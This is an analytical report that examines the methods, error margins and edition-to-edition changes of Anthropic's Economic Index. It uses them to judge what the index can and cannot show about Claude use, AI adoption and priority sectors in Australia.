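| Measure | What Claude estimates | Claude.ai, November 2025 | API, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use case | Whether the purpose is work, coursework or personal | 46% work, 19% coursework, 35% personal | 74% work |
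| AI autonomy | How far the user leaves decisions to Claude, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme) | 3.4 | Lower |
| Task success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% | 49% |
| Task complexity | Time a competent professional would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| | Time the person needs with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| | Whether the conversation contains several tasks | 9% do | – |
| Skills | Whether the user could have done the task alone | 88% could | – |
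| | Years of education needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 | – |
| | Years of education needed to understand the response | 12.2 | – |

Claude might classify the bookkeeper's letter as a single, successful work task with an autonomy score of 2. It might also judge that she could have written the letter herself, and estimate that it would take half an hour without AI and five minutes with it. These answers are invented, but they show how the measures improve on the O*NET label alone. A letter chasing a flatmate for rent would probably get the same label as hers but a different use case.

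Autonomy measures how much Claude has to decide, which is different from automation. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French. This counts as automation because the user hands over the whole job, but autonomy is low because the original text largely determines the translation. In June, Anthropic found the lowest autonomy in calculations, translations and question-and-answer sessions, and the highest in work such as building apps, games and presentations.

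The autonomy scale may be coarse. According to Anthropic, requests for help with software and with everyday life both averaged about 3.5, although 64 per cent of the software requests were for work, compared with only 17 per cent of the everyday ones. The two kinds of request may leave Claude similar room for judgement. A model scoring requests from 1 to 5 may also tend to give 3 or 4.

Anthropic validated the new questions by comparing Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai conversations. These came from people who had sent feedback, which gives the company permission to read the text. For the API, it used internal and artificial data. It reworded some questions and dropped those that performed badly. Claude's answers to a simple question about task success matched human ratings better than its answers to an elaborate one. Claude did better on the two time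 estimates and on autonomy when it wrote out its reasoning first.

The standard for passing was "directional accuracy", meaning that if Claude scores one group of tasks higher than another, the first group should really be higher, though the numbers themselves may be off. Anthropic warned against treating any of the measures as exact. The chapter that introduces them gives no rate of agreement with human raters.

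Claude's estimates have some outside support. Its time estimates correlate with the time that software engineering tasks actually took, and its education estimates correlate with how many workers in an occupation have a degree. Neither correlation does much to show whether half an hour is right for a bookkeeper's letter.

The time estimates are the easiest to misuse. Both figures, three hours without AI and a quarter of an hour with it, are guesses by the same model, and a few very long tasks can pull up an average, so they are weak evidence of a twelvefold saving. Claude also judged that a third of the conversations had not succeeded, and a failed attempt doesn't save the estimated three hours. The success measure is limited too, because Claude judges its own work from the transcript alone. The transcript doesn't show whether the bookkeeper's customer paid a week later, which is the only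 result the bookkeeper cares about.

### How often the labels are wrong

Handa and colleagues checked 150 of the O*NET assignments by hand. They judged the label acceptable in 95.3 per cent of cases at the top of the tree, 91.3 per cent in the middle and 86 per cent for individual tasks. In a similar check of 150 examples for the five modes, Claude's choice was the best in 90.7 per cent of cases.

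These results are respectable but uncertain. With a sample of 150, the 86 per cent figure has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points either way. A task label passed if it was acceptable, which is an easier standard than being the best available. The conversations again came from people who had sent feedback, and they may not be typical. Handa and colleagues expected accuracy to improve with better models, and it probably has.

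As a second check, Handa and colleagues matched clusters of conversations, rather than single conversations, to O*NET. The correlation between the two methods' results was at least 0.95 for major occupation groups, but fell as low as 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for individual tasks. Part of the disagreement arises because O*NET contains many near-duplicate entries, including two for what is essentially troubleshooting a computer system. The index is therefore more reliable for a broad group such as office work than for an occupation such as bookkeeping, and its figures for a single task, such as writing overdue-invoice letters, warrant caution.

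Personal use is a different problem, because a correct label can still mislead. When the index launched, Deep Ganguli, who led Anthropic's societal impacts team, told Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that the sample was filtered to conversations "actually about work", but Handa and colleagues found that 23 per cent of the filtered conversations were not about work. They kept them because most still matched an occupational task: planning a holiday resembles what a travel agent does, and devising a trading strategy resembles a financial analyst's work. That is a fair reason if the aim is to learn what AI can do, but 23 per cent is a large share of non-work conversations for an agency counting what workers do with AI.

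The mix of questions people ask Claude can change the index's economic results even when jobs stay the same. Anthropic estimates the value of tasks on Claude.ai from the US wages of people who do them for a living. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, partly because people asked more personal questions about sports, shopping and home maintenance.

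Some conversations don't fit the index's categories. In November 2025, 3.0 per cent of Claude.ai conversations counted as neither automation nor augmentation. O*NET also can't list every task in the economy, and it will be slow to include any new kinds of work that AI creates. Claude either gives such work an existing label that fits poorly or leaves it unlabelled.

The public files for January 2026 include 95 per cent confidence intervals for the averages. These should cover chance variation in which conversations entered the sample. With a million conversations, that variation is usually the smallest concern, and the intervals can't show whether Claude misread the conversations.

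### What changed between editions

Anthropic told Axios at the start that it planned to update the index every six months, but the gaps between updates have varied from about six weeks to almost six months.

| Edition | Period covered | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | One week in December 2024 for tasks and modes | O*NET tasks, automation and augmentation |
| March 2025 | February and March 2025 | Data on clusters of requests |
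| September 2025 | August 2025 | Countries, US states, API traffic |
| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | The nine new estimates, regions outside the US |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | Choice of model, differences between new and long-standing users |
| June 2026, "Cadences" | April and May 2026 | Continuous sampling, monthly data, types of output, a survey of users |

As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic's index page listed no later edition. In July Anthropic (2026) released a connector that lets people query the data by asking Claude.

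"Cadences" changed the sampling method the most. Each earlier edition sampled conversations over seven days. Anthropic now samples them every day, which has shown how much a single week can mislead. Personal use rises from about 35 per cent on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. None of the editions covers 30 June, when the Australian financial year ends and bookkeepers might use Claude quite differently.

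The academic calendar had already complicated an earlier comparison. Coursework fell from 19 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12 per cent in February 2026, and Anthropic attributed some of the fall to students being on winter break. Most Australian universities had not started their academic year by 12 February either.

The June edition also merged chat with Cowork under the name "Claude conversations", so its consumer figures cover a wider set of products than before. It added a label for what each conversation produced, with more than 30 types, from recipes to database queries. The bookkeeper's letter would probably count as an email draft, a type that made up 7 per cent of work conversations. The output label may be the easiest for an outsider to understand, because it doesn't rely on American job titles.

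Comparisons also become unreliable when users move between products. Programmers have been shifting from the Claude.ai chat to Claude Code, whose requests Anthropic counts in its API sample. Claude Code splits work into many small requests, and Claude labels each as a separate task. Part of the fall in coding on Claude.ai therefore comes from programmers switching products, and is weak evidence of how much they use AI.

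The share of occupations in which Claude had been used for at least a quarter of tasks rose from about 36 per cent in the first edition to 49 per cent by early 2026. The later figure pools all the samples up to then, and a task stays counted once it has appeared, so a figure calculated this way can only go up. Some of the increase comes from taking more samples.

The least visible change between editions is the model that labels the conversations. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the March 2025 edition, Sonnet 4 for September 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 for January 2026. In September, Anthropic labelled the same August conversations with both the old model and the new one. Sonnet 4 classed 49 per cent of them as automation, and Anthropic announced that automation had exceeded augmentation for the first time. Sonnet 3.7 classed 45 per cent as automation. About 4 per cent of conversations fitted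 neither class under Sonnet 4, and if the same was true under Sonnet 3.7, augmentation would still have led by about 51 per cent to 45.

Three months later Anthropic reported that automation had fallen back by four points, to 45 per cent, and suggested that new product features had made people work more collaboratively. That may be right, since the shift appeared across many kinds of work, but it also coincided with another change of model, and the previous model change had made a four-point difference too. Anthropic describes such effects as modest. They are modest for most purposes, but not for a government that wants to detect a change of a few points over a year.

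The remedy is for Anthropic to label each new sample with both the old model and the new one and publish both results, as it did in September 2025. This shouldn't be expensive. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio on 100,000 conversations at US$48.81, or less than US$500 for a million.

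## Claude usage in Australia and how it differs from AI adoption

Anthropic compares places with a score it calls the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI), which adjusts the volume of Claude conversations for population:

> AUI = a place's share of Claude usage ÷ its share of the working-age population

A score of 1 means that Claude usage is proportional to the working-age population, defined as people aged 15 to 64. Usage includes conversations by people over 64, even though the population figure excludes them.

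Australia produced 1.6 per cent of the sampled conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026. Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) gave it a score of 4.1, meaning that its share of conversations was 4.1 times its share of the working-age population that Anthropic counted. This implies a population share of about 0.39 per cent. Australians produced about 16,000 of the million conversations in the sample, compared with about 3,900 if use had been proportional to population.

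The AUI score is relative. Countries' shares of usage must add up to 100 per cent, so the population-weighted average score is always 1, and one country's score can rise only if another's falls. If Australian use grew by half in a year when worldwide use doubled, Australia's share would drop from 1.6 to 1.2 per cent and its score from 4.1 to about 3.1. If Australian use stayed the same while use everywhere else shrank by a third, its score would rise to 6.1. A department that wants to know whether Australians are using Claude more needs a count of conversations or users, which the AUI does not provide.

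### What Australians use Claude for

Anthropic published its country brief on 31 March 2026 to mark the MOU and the coming Sydney office. It classed 46 per cent of Australian conversations as work, 7 per cent as coursework and 47 per cent as personal. Anthropic attributes the small coursework share to income, since people in richer countries generally use Claude less for study and more for personal purposes. The summer break at Australian universities probably lowered the share too.

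Coding makes up a smaller share of Claude use in Australia than it does globally. Among the 100 most common tasks, the share in computer and mathematical occupations was 8.0 percentage points below the global figure. The average gap for the English-speaking countries in the comparison was 8.9 points, so Australia is typical of that group. The global figure includes countries such as India, where coding made up more than half of use in August 2025.

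Australia differs more from the other English-speaking countries in the tasks that make up for its lower share of coding. Management tasks were 2.3 percentage points above the global share, compared with 1.2 in the other countries, and office and administrative tasks were 1.3 points above, compared with 0.1. Education tasks were 2.7 points below the global share in Australia but 1.6 points above it in the other countries. The difference in education may be partly seasonal, since students in America, Britain and Canada were in class that week.

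Claude estimated that the average Australian task would take a skilled professional 2.7 hours without AI, compared with 3.3 hours across countries. The mix of requests probably explains some of the difference. In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that software requests averaged 3.3 hours and help with everyday life averaged 1.8. A country with less coding and more personal planning will therefore have shorter tasks on average, even if its people do each kind of task the same way as everyone else.

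Australia's autonomy score, which measures how far users leave decisions to Claude, was 3.38 out of 5. Anthropic describes this as low and interprets it as a sign that Australians keep more of the decisions themselves, but the worldwide average in November was only slightly higher, at 3.4. Later data, from the mid-2026 edition, also showed a difference in this direction, with augmentation accounting for 54.5 per cent of use in Australia and 51.4 per cent globally, as Tarre (2026) reported in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*.

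Anthropic also found that Australian use was unusually varied. The 100 most common tasks made up 47.3 per cent of use in Australia, against 52.3 per cent worldwide. However, only 171 distinct tasks appear in the Australian data, compared with 3,258 globally, presumably because most tasks had too few Australian conversations to meet the privacy minimum. Analysts studying a single industry are limited to those 171 tasks.

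### Third, seventh and first

Australia's rank by AUI has moved a great deal in under a year.

| Period sampled | Rank | AUI | Share of global usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 3rd | 4.10 | 1.9% |
| February 2026 | 7th | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| April and May 2026 | 1st | Above 6 | – |

Australia narrowly took the third place that the government quoted in its National AI Plan. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic gave Australia 4.10 and New Zealand 4.05. New Zealand's figure came from about 3,600 conversations and has a margin of error of roughly 0.13 either way, so the two countries could easily have swapped places in another sample from the same week.

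By February, Australia's score had not changed, but Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States and Canada had all overtaken it. Canada had scored 2.91 in August. Usage also became more concentrated, with the top 20 countries accounting for 48 per cent of per-capita usage, up from 45 per cent in the previous edition, according to Anthropic (2026).

Australia's score was 4.1 in both editions, even though its share of usage fell from 1.9 to 1.6 per cent. For the score to stay the same, Australia's share of the population counted must also have fallen, from about 0.46 to 0.39 per cent. Births and migration couldn't have caused that drop in six months, and rounding is too small to explain it. Anthropic probably counted more countries or switched to different population figures. On the August population base, February's score would have been about 3.5.

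Enlarging the population base multiplies every country's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order of the countries already in the ranking. In this case the rank was a better guide than the score, which didn't show that Australians' use of Claude slipped relative to the rest of the world between August and February.

Australian use then rose sharply. Tarre reported that Anthropic, in media material accompanying the June 2026 edition, put it at more than six times what population would predict. Singapore came second and Switzerland third, according to Future Campus' *AI Assisted Homework Helps Australia To Global Lead in AI Usage*. Israel, which had led with 7.00 in August, must have dropped below Australia. If Anthropic used the same population base as in February, Australia's share of usage rose from 1.6 to at least 2.3 per cent in about three months.

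Some of the increase may be real growth, since Anthropic was opening an office in Sydney and had been in the Australian news for weeks. But in the same edition Anthropic switched to continuous sampling and merged chat with Cowork. Either change could have raised Australia's score, for instance if Australians used Claude less than usual in the February week or took up Cowork early. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing one month's score under both methods.

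Homework explains less of the rise in Australia's usage score from 4.1 to 6 than the Future Campus headline implies. It was the largest category of Australian use, at 9.3 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in Singapore and 6.2 per cent in Switzerland. If every Australian homework request were removed and other countries' requests were kept, the score would still be about 5.4. The return of students to university therefore adds a little to the rise but can't account for most of it.

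### States and territories

Anthropic calculates each state's score against the Australian average, so a state with a score of 1 uses Claude at the national rate. Anthropic published each state's share of conversations but not the number of conversations, which is easy to estimate because 1.6 per cent of a million is 16,000. For a count from a random sample, the 95 per cent margin of error is about twice the square root of the count.

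| State or territory | Share of Australian use | AUI (Australia = 1) | Conversations, about | Margin of error, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 37.2% | 1.20 | 5,950 | ±3% |
| Victoria | 30.8% | 1.19 | 4,930 | ±3% |
| Queensland | 17.7% | Below 1 | 2,830 | ±4% |
| Western Australia | 7.6% | 0.68 | 1,220 | ±6% |
| South Australia | 4.6% | Below 1 | 740 | ±7% |
| Australian Capital Territory | 1.4% | Below 1 | 220 | ±13% |
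| Tasmania | 0.6% | 0.32 | 100 | ±20% |
| Northern Territory | 0.1% | 0.12 | 16 | ±50% |

New South Wales and Victoria are too close to rank. Western Australia is clearly below both, with a plausible range of 0.64 to 0.72. The Northern Territory's range runs from about 0.06 to 0.18, so the data show only that its use was low. Chance alone could raise the number of Territory conversations from 16 to 24 in the next sample, which would increase the Territory's score by half. If Territorians used Claude for work as often as other Australians, about seven of the 16 conversations were for work, far too few to divide by occupation.

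The true error is probably larger, because the square-root rule assumes that conversations are independent. Anthropic counts conversations rather than people, and one person can have several. Sixteen conversations might come from six or seven users, so the count could drop noticeably if one of them went on holiday. Anthropic's usual minimum of 100 conversations for a state would exclude the Northern Territory and possibly Tasmania.

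Anthropic infers location from IP addresses, which adds further errors. For example, usage at a mine in the Pilbara would count toward the New South Wales total if the mine's internet traffic left through a gateway in Sydney. In the September edition, Anthropic also discarded traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), which many employers require for remote work.

States that score low within Australia can still be above the world average. Multiplying a state's score by the national score of 4.1 converts it to the global scale, which gives about 2.8 for Western Australia and 1.3 for Tasmania. Only the Northern Territory, at roughly 0.5, falls below the world average.

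Anthropic suggests that the kinds of jobs in each state explain the pattern better than income does. Western Australia has the highest output per person but low use, while New South Wales and Victoria have slightly below-average output and many people in finance, professional services and technology. Anthropic acknowledges that eight states and territories are too few to test this. Output per person is also a poor measure of income in a mining state, where much of the value goes to companies whose shareholders live elsewhere. However, Anthropic found that differences in the share of computer and mathematical workers account for nearly two-thirds of the variation in scores between US states, which supports the explanation about jobs.

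Canberra's low usage score is harder to explain. The Australian Capital Territory scored below 1, although it is a seat of government full of office workers, like Washington, D.C. In August 2025 Washington had the highest score of any American state or district, at 3.82, with heavy use for editing documents. Anthropic suspects barriers to adoption in Australia's public service. Public servants may also be using AI without raising the territory's score, either through a rival's model that their department supplies or through a VPN that takes them out of the data.

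### Usage and adoption

Adoption is the share of people or firms that use AI of any make. The AUI depends on adoption, but only as one of three factors:

> Claude conversations per person = share of people who use AI × share of AI users who use Claude × conversations per Claude user

Roy Morgan's *13.6 million Australians now use AI tools* (2026) drew on a survey of 14,646 people aged 14 and over, conducted from January to March 2026. It found that 58 per cent used AI tools in an average four weeks. ChatGPT had 10.5 million users, Google's Gemini 5 million, Microsoft's Copilot 4 million and Claude 777,000. About 3 per cent of Australians, or one in 17 of those who used AI, were using Claude at around the time the country ranked seventh in the world for Claude use.

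If Claude's share of AI users rose from 5.7 to 8.6 per cent and nothing else changed anywhere, Australia's score would rise from 4.1 to just over 6, roughly the increase seen in mid-2026. This could happen without any more Australians taking up AI, if some ChatGPT users also tried Claude.

It is hard to tell whether that happened, because surveys give very different numbers of Claude users. Telsyte's *Four in five AI users now engage monthly* (2026), based on an online survey of 2,023 people in April and May, put the number at 2.9 million, almost four times Roy Morgan's figure. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Claude use may have grown quickly in the autumn, but Telsyte also asked a different question. It counted 17.4 million AI users, of whom only 14.3 million used AI at least monthly, and it included features built into phones. Even on Telsyte's count, Claude ranked seventh among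 AI services in Australia.

Usage and adoption come apart in quite ordinary situations.

If one consultant in Melbourne has 100 conversations with Claude in a week and 100 people in Hobart have one each, the two cities contribute equally to usage, but Melbourne has one adopter and Hobart has 100. Anthropic has found that sampling by user instead of by conversation gives similar results overall, which supports the reported mix of tasks but doesn't show how many people use Claude.

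If an Adelaide freight company gave its 500 office staff Microsoft Copilot and no other AI tool, a survey would count the company as an adopter with 500 potential users, but the Economic Index would record none of their use. If the company had switched from Claude, the index would show a fall in Claude use even though the staff still worked with AI as before.

An Australian physiotherapy clinic's booking software might use Claude to write appointment reminders. If the software company's requests reach the index at all, they go into the API data, which have no country breakdown. The clinic's owner may not know that an AI model writes the reminders and may say in a survey that the business uses no AI, so neither source would show this use in Australia.

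A firm can adopt Claude more widely but disappear from the index's Australian figures. This happens if its staff have been using their own Pro accounts, which the index samples, and the firm then buys everyone an Enterprise plan, which the January 2026 edition didn't cover.

These differences help explain a conflict in the evidence. The government cited Australia's high rank for Claude use as a sign that Australians take readily to AI. But *Technology Investment and AI* (2025), an article by staff of the Reserve Bank of Australia, reviewed international surveys and found that Australia was at the lower end of advanced economies for both adoption of AI and trust in it. Australia could rank high for Claude use and low for AI adoption if it has a fairly small group of AI users who favour Claude or use it heavily. The surveys are better evidence about Australians in general because they asked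 people about AI from any company.

### What surveys of firms and workers find

The official figure for AI adoption by businesses comes from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2026). The National AI Centre commissions a monthly tracker of small and medium firms, and *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) describes the results. National Australia Bank, one of the country's largest lenders, gives its own estimate in *Australian economy getting real about AI*, and *NAB report reveals AI adoption highest for SMEs* (Tse, 2026) describes how the bank got it. The Reserve Bank interviewed larger companies for its article.

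| Source | Firms surveyed | Period of survey | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Bureau of Statistics | Nearly 7,000 with employees, all sizes | October 2025 to February 2026, asking about 2024–25 | 12% |
| Saadeldin | At least 400 small and medium firms a month | December 2025 to February 2026 | 43% |
| NAB | About 670 small and medium firms outside farming | November and December 2025 | 42% |
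| RBA | 105 medium and large firms | June to August 2025 | About two-thirds |

The 12 per cent and 43 per cent figures can't both measure the same thing. Firm size doesn't explain the gap, because the Bureau's rate for small and micro businesses was only about 11 per cent. Timing explains some of it, since the Bureau asked about the year to June 2025. But the National AI Centre's figure was 45 per cent in the previous quarter, so adoption wasn't rising quickly by then.

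The difference between the questions probably matters more. The Bureau asked businesses to tick the technologies they used from a list that included AI, and it warns that the question doesn't measure how much a business uses AI. The National AI Centre's survey is about AI from the start and counts any level of adoption, including limited, one-off use. An owner who sometimes asks ChatGPT to tidy up a quote might well leave the AI box unticked in the Bureau's survey but answer yes in the Centre's.

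The Australian Bureau of Statistics' survey is the best of the four for comparing firms of different sizes. The Bureau's *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25* reports that 35 per cent of large businesses used AI, up from 9 per cent in 2021–22, and 22 per cent of medium-sized ones, up from 3 per cent. The National AI Centre's tracker is much quicker but less precise. With about 1,200 responses a quarter, its margin of error is about three percentage points, so the dip from 45 to 43 per cent may be noise.

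The Reserve Bank's sample is too small and too heavily weighted towards established companies to give a national rate, but its staff used guided interviews to ask how, and how much, firms were using AI. Nearly 40 per cent of the firms reported minimal use, typically summarising emails and doing research with an off-the-shelf assistant such as Copilot or ChatGPT. About 30 per cent had gone further, for example by using AI for demand forecasting or fraud detection.

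Surveys of workers give even higher figures. Humanova's *Most Australian office workers use AI* (2026) reported that seven in ten knowledge workers use AI regularly at work, based on a YouGov survey of more than 1,000. People Matters' *1.5 million Australians turn to AI before managers for workplace advice* reported that a survey of a similar size for ELMO, which sells human resources software, found 72 per cent of employees using AI at work. Employees may use AI in firms that don't think of themselves as adopters, and a business survey counts a large firm once however many people it employs.

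Surveys of individuals also give figures that are hard to reconcile. ANU's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026) found that 48.6 per cent of adults had used generative AI at least once. The Australian National University and Google surveyed more than 3,500 people for the study, in late 2025 according to ANU's *AI Adoption in Australia*. A few months later, Roy Morgan found 58 per cent using AI tools in an average four weeks. That figure should be the lower of the two, since everyone who used AI in a given four weeks has also used it at least once. Several million Australians may have started using AI over the summer, but more likely much of the gap comes from how each survey found its respondents and worded its questions.

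The Economic Index can't settle these disagreements, but it can capture AI use that surveys of firms miss. Many companies told the Reserve Bank that employees, rather than management, were leading the adoption of AI. If an employee prepares the firm's quotes on a personal Claude account, that use appears in the index with a task label, even if the boss tells a survey that the firm doesn't use AI. Unlike the index, however, the surveys cover Copilot and ChatGPT, which most of those employees are more likely to be using.

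A department could take the level of adoption from a survey and the mix of tasks from the index, if it assumed that people use Claude for much the same things as other models. The Bureau plans to ask more about AI in its survey for 2026–27. If it keeps to the same schedule, those results will appear in mid-2028.

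## What the index shows about natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and finance

The four priority sectors in clause 3.1 of the MOU are industries, but the Economic Index sorts conversations by task and groups the tasks by occupation. The published fields listed in Anthropic's documentation include nothing about the user's employer, so an analyst who wants a figure for mining or hospitals has to map tasks to occupations and then occupations to industries.

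### Three accountants

A task is a piece of work, such as checking a budget. An occupation is a kind of job made up of many tasks. An industry is a group of employers that provide similar goods or services, and it employs people in many occupations.

Suppose there are three accountants, one at an iron ore mine in the Pilbara, one at a bank in Sydney and one at a hospital in Hobart. Each gives Claude a month of figures and asks why spending exceeded the budget. The mine overspent on diesel, the bank on software licences and the hospital on agency nurses. Claude would probably match all three conversations to the same O*NET task, analysing financial reports, and the index would count them all under "Business and Financial Operations". Australian employment statistics would put the accountants in the same occupation but in three different industries.

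The mentions of diesel and nurses are the only hints of the industry, and the task label omits both. Even the employer's identity would not always show which industry the work was for. If the mine used an outside accounting firm, the statistics would count its accountant under professional services.

Each sector also employs people whose jobs have little to do with its main business. Banks have programmers, mines have cooks and nurses, and hospitals have lawyers. A sector's use of Claude is therefore spread across most of the index's 22 occupation groups and mixed with use from other industries.

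The task label can also point to the wrong occupation, as with the Brisbane bookkeeper's letter. In the survey of Claude users that Anthropic launched in April 2026, 23 per cent of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4 per cent of sessions, so managers evidently use Claude mostly for other tasks.

### From American tasks to Australian industries

DEWR has already built part of the conversion an agency would need. For *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), it mapped Anthropic's observed exposure scores from US occupations to the Australian and New Zealand Standard Classification of Occupations (ANZSCO). Anthropic publishes the scores under the 2018 edition of the US codes, but the table that links US codes to ANZSCO uses the 2010 edition, so DEWR first had to convert between editions. Where several US occupations matched one Australian occupation, it averaged their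 scores. This left 91 of the 355 Australian occupations without a score.

DEWR checked that the 91 were not unusually exposed to AI, which was enough for its purpose. An agency studying sectors would also have to check whether they were concentrated in particular industries.

Averaging works for scores but not for counts. If two US occupations with scores of 0.2 and 0.4 match one Australian occupation, 0.3 is a reasonable score for it. If they have 20 and 40 conversations, the Australian occupation should get all 60. If one US occupation covers two Australian ones, someone has to decide how to divide its conversations between them.

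A hypothetical example about accountants shows how the errors build up. In it, 160 Australian conversations, or 1 per cent of the February 2026 sample, match tasks from the US occupation "Accountants and Auditors". That proportion is invented, as are all the others here except the 46 per cent.

1. **Shared tasks.** Bookkeeping clerks also do one of the tasks, which accounts for 40 of the conversations. The index splits these evenly, so 20 go to the clerks and 140 remain.
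2. **Purpose.** Some users are doing their own tax returns. If 46 per cent of the conversations are for work, the average for Australian use as a whole, 64 remain. The public files give the actual split for a task if it has enough conversations.
3. **Occupation.** ANZSCO separates accountants from auditors, whom it groups with company secretaries and corporate treasurers. If accountants outnumber that group nine to one, they get 58 conversations.
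4. **Industry.** If 3 per cent of accountants work in mining, 12 per cent in finance and 4 per cent in healthcare, those sectors get about two, seven and two conversations.

The last step is the biggest problem because it assumes that an accountant at a mine uses Claude as often as one at a bank, when the government would be trying to find out whether such differences exist. A mining figure calculated this way would mostly reflect employment data. It would rise if mines hired more accountants, but would barely change if every mine in the country banned Claude.

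The employment data are also sparse at this level of detail. According to Jobs and Skills Australia's *Jobs and Skills Atlas Methodology* (2026), the Labour Force Survey has a sample of about 50,000 people. Roughly 32,000 of them will have jobs, since 64 per cent of people aged 15 and over are in work. If one worker in 70 is an accountant and 3 per cent of accountants work in mining, the survey includes about 14 mining accountants. The Census covers everyone but takes place only every five years.

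The survey also counts workers where they live, while the index locates Claude users by their internet connection. An engineer who lives in Brisbane and flies to a mine in Western Australia counts towards Queensland's employment figures, but could appear in either state's Claude data.

Australia replaced its occupation classification, ANZSCO, with the Occupation Standard Classification for Australia (OSCA) in December 2024. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) last published employment by ANZSCO occupation for the February 2026 quarter, and DEWR expected the figures to resume under OSCA in late 2026. The correspondence tables listed in ABS's *Data downloads* (2024) link OSCA to ANZSCO, New Zealand's new list and the international classification, ISCO-08, but not to US codes.

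An agency would therefore have to convert US codes to OSCA through either ANZSCO or ISCO-08. The ISCO-08 route still passes through a classification that divides jobs differently. At the unit group level, which DEWR used, ISCO-08 has 436 groups and ANZSCO has 364, according to ABS's *Relationship to other occupation classifications*.

OSCA may change soon. According to the ABS's *OSCA* (2024), consultation on a draft update closed on 18 September 2026, and the Bureau is reviewing the responses. Jobs and Skills Australia has started moving its own figures to OSCA, but the OSCA profiles in its *Occupation and Industry Profiles* so far use data from the 2021 Census, which predates ChatGPT.

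An agency should need to convert the American codes only if it wants to learn what people actually do with Claude. Jobs and Skills Australia's *Our Gen AI Transition* already examines each industry's exposure to AI, meaning what AI could do there, using scores assigned directly to Australian occupations.

### How many conversations each sector would supply

The MOU does not define the four sectors, so the table uses the nearest official industries. The match is loose for healthcare, because the official industry includes aged care, disability services and child care. The shares of output and employment are round figures for the mid-2020s. Roughly 7,400 of the 16,000 Australian conversations sampled in February were for work. The last column shows how many of these would have come from each industry if its workers used Claude at the national rate.

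| Priority sector | Nearest industry | Share of output, about | Share of employment, about | Work conversations, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural resources | Mining | 10–12% | 2% | 150 |
| Agriculture | Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 2–3% | 2% | 150 |
| Healthcare | Health care and social assistance | 8% | 16% | 1,200 |
| Financial services | Finance and insurance | 7–8% | 4% | 300 |

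Mining supplies few conversations relative to its share of the economy because it employs few people. If its 150 conversations covered 20 tasks, each would average seven or eight, about half the first edition's minimum of 15. A rise from 150 to 180 between two samples could easily be chance. In Western Australia, about 560 of the 1,220 conversations would be for work. If miners supplied a tenth of those, the state's figure for mining would be based on 56 conversations.

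These numbers are valid only if someone can identify the mining conversations. The public data contain 171 distinct tasks for Australia, about 5 per cent of the 3,258 that appear worldwide.

Anthropic's figures also imply that at least 19 per cent of use falls outside those 171 tasks. The top 100 account for 47.3 per cent of use, an average of 0.47 per cent each. None of the other 71 can exceed that average, so together they add at most 34 per cent. The real share outside the 171 is probably much higher, because a few tasks usually dominate and the rest are far less common.

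Because the list leaves out tasks that fall below a minimum count, it tends to omit the ones that distinguish a mine or a farm from an ordinary office. Correcting software and drafting letters are common in every industry, so they easily pass the minimum. Interpreting drill samples and planning a herd's feed are rare, so they are more likely to be left out.

### Natural resources and agriculture

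Much of a mining company's work is done at a desk. Engineers write specifications, geologists interpret surveys, and other staff prepare safety procedures, tenders and environmental reports. Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) reports that a language model could theoretically help with 84.8 per cent of tasks in US architecture and engineering occupations and 77 per cent in life and social sciences. These figures come from American jobs and measure possible rather than actual use, but they suggest that Claude could be useful to a mine's professional staff.

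The Australian data has no direct result for mining. The closest is for tasks in life, physical and social science, which were 1.3 percentage points above their global share. That group includes geologists, but also biologists, economists and psychologists. Workers who dig are in "Construction and Extraction", which also covers carpenters and plumbers, and which Anthropic found under-represented in Claude sessions worldwide. Western Australia's low usage is consistent with mining jobs involving little use of Claude, but it could also reflect large companies giving staff another product or a business account.

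The index is based on Claude conversations, so a government that relied on it to track AI in mining would miss changes to physical work, such as the driverless haul trucks that mining companies already run in the Pilbara. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), a separate study based on US data, today's robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks, though mostly in limited settings, and are cheap enough to compete with human labour for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. Driving is highly exposed to automation by robots, unlike general repair work.

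Agriculture is harder to find because both the US and Australian classifications count people who run farms as managers, in the same major group as chief executives. The US group called "Farming, Fishing, and Forestry" mainly covers hired workers and their supervisors, so an analyst who looked only there would miss most of the people who make a farm's decisions. Farmers may account for some of Australia's above-average share of management tasks, but the published figures can't show how much.

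A farmer might ask Claude to explain a fertiliser label, draft a grant application or compare the cost of two tractors. In classifying these requests for the index, Claude would match them to the tasks of an agronomist, a grant writer and a purchasing officer. It could easily misclassify some as personal use, since family farms often mix household and business affairs. Anthropic gives physical farm work as an example of what a language model still can't do. The index could therefore cover at most a farm's paperwork, which it doesn't currently report separately.

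### Healthcare and financial services

Healthcare has enough workers to supply a useful sample, but their use of Claude is hard to distinguish from that of patients. A nurse who checks whether two medicines interact and a patient who asks the same question at home may get the same task label. In Australia, the cluster of requests for health and well-being support was 1.8 percentage points above its global share, and Anthropic classes it as personal use. A rise in health tasks could mean that hospitals are adopting AI, or that more people are asking Claude about their own health.

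The split between work and personal use helps with the more common tasks, but it doesn't distinguish a hospital nurse from a nurse who works for an insurer, and it counts a quick query the same as an afternoon's analysis. Conversation length also varies widely between occupations. In Anthropic's June figures, work conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens (units of text) as those matched to statistical assistants' tasks. The same number of conversations may therefore represent much less use in pharmacy than in statistics.

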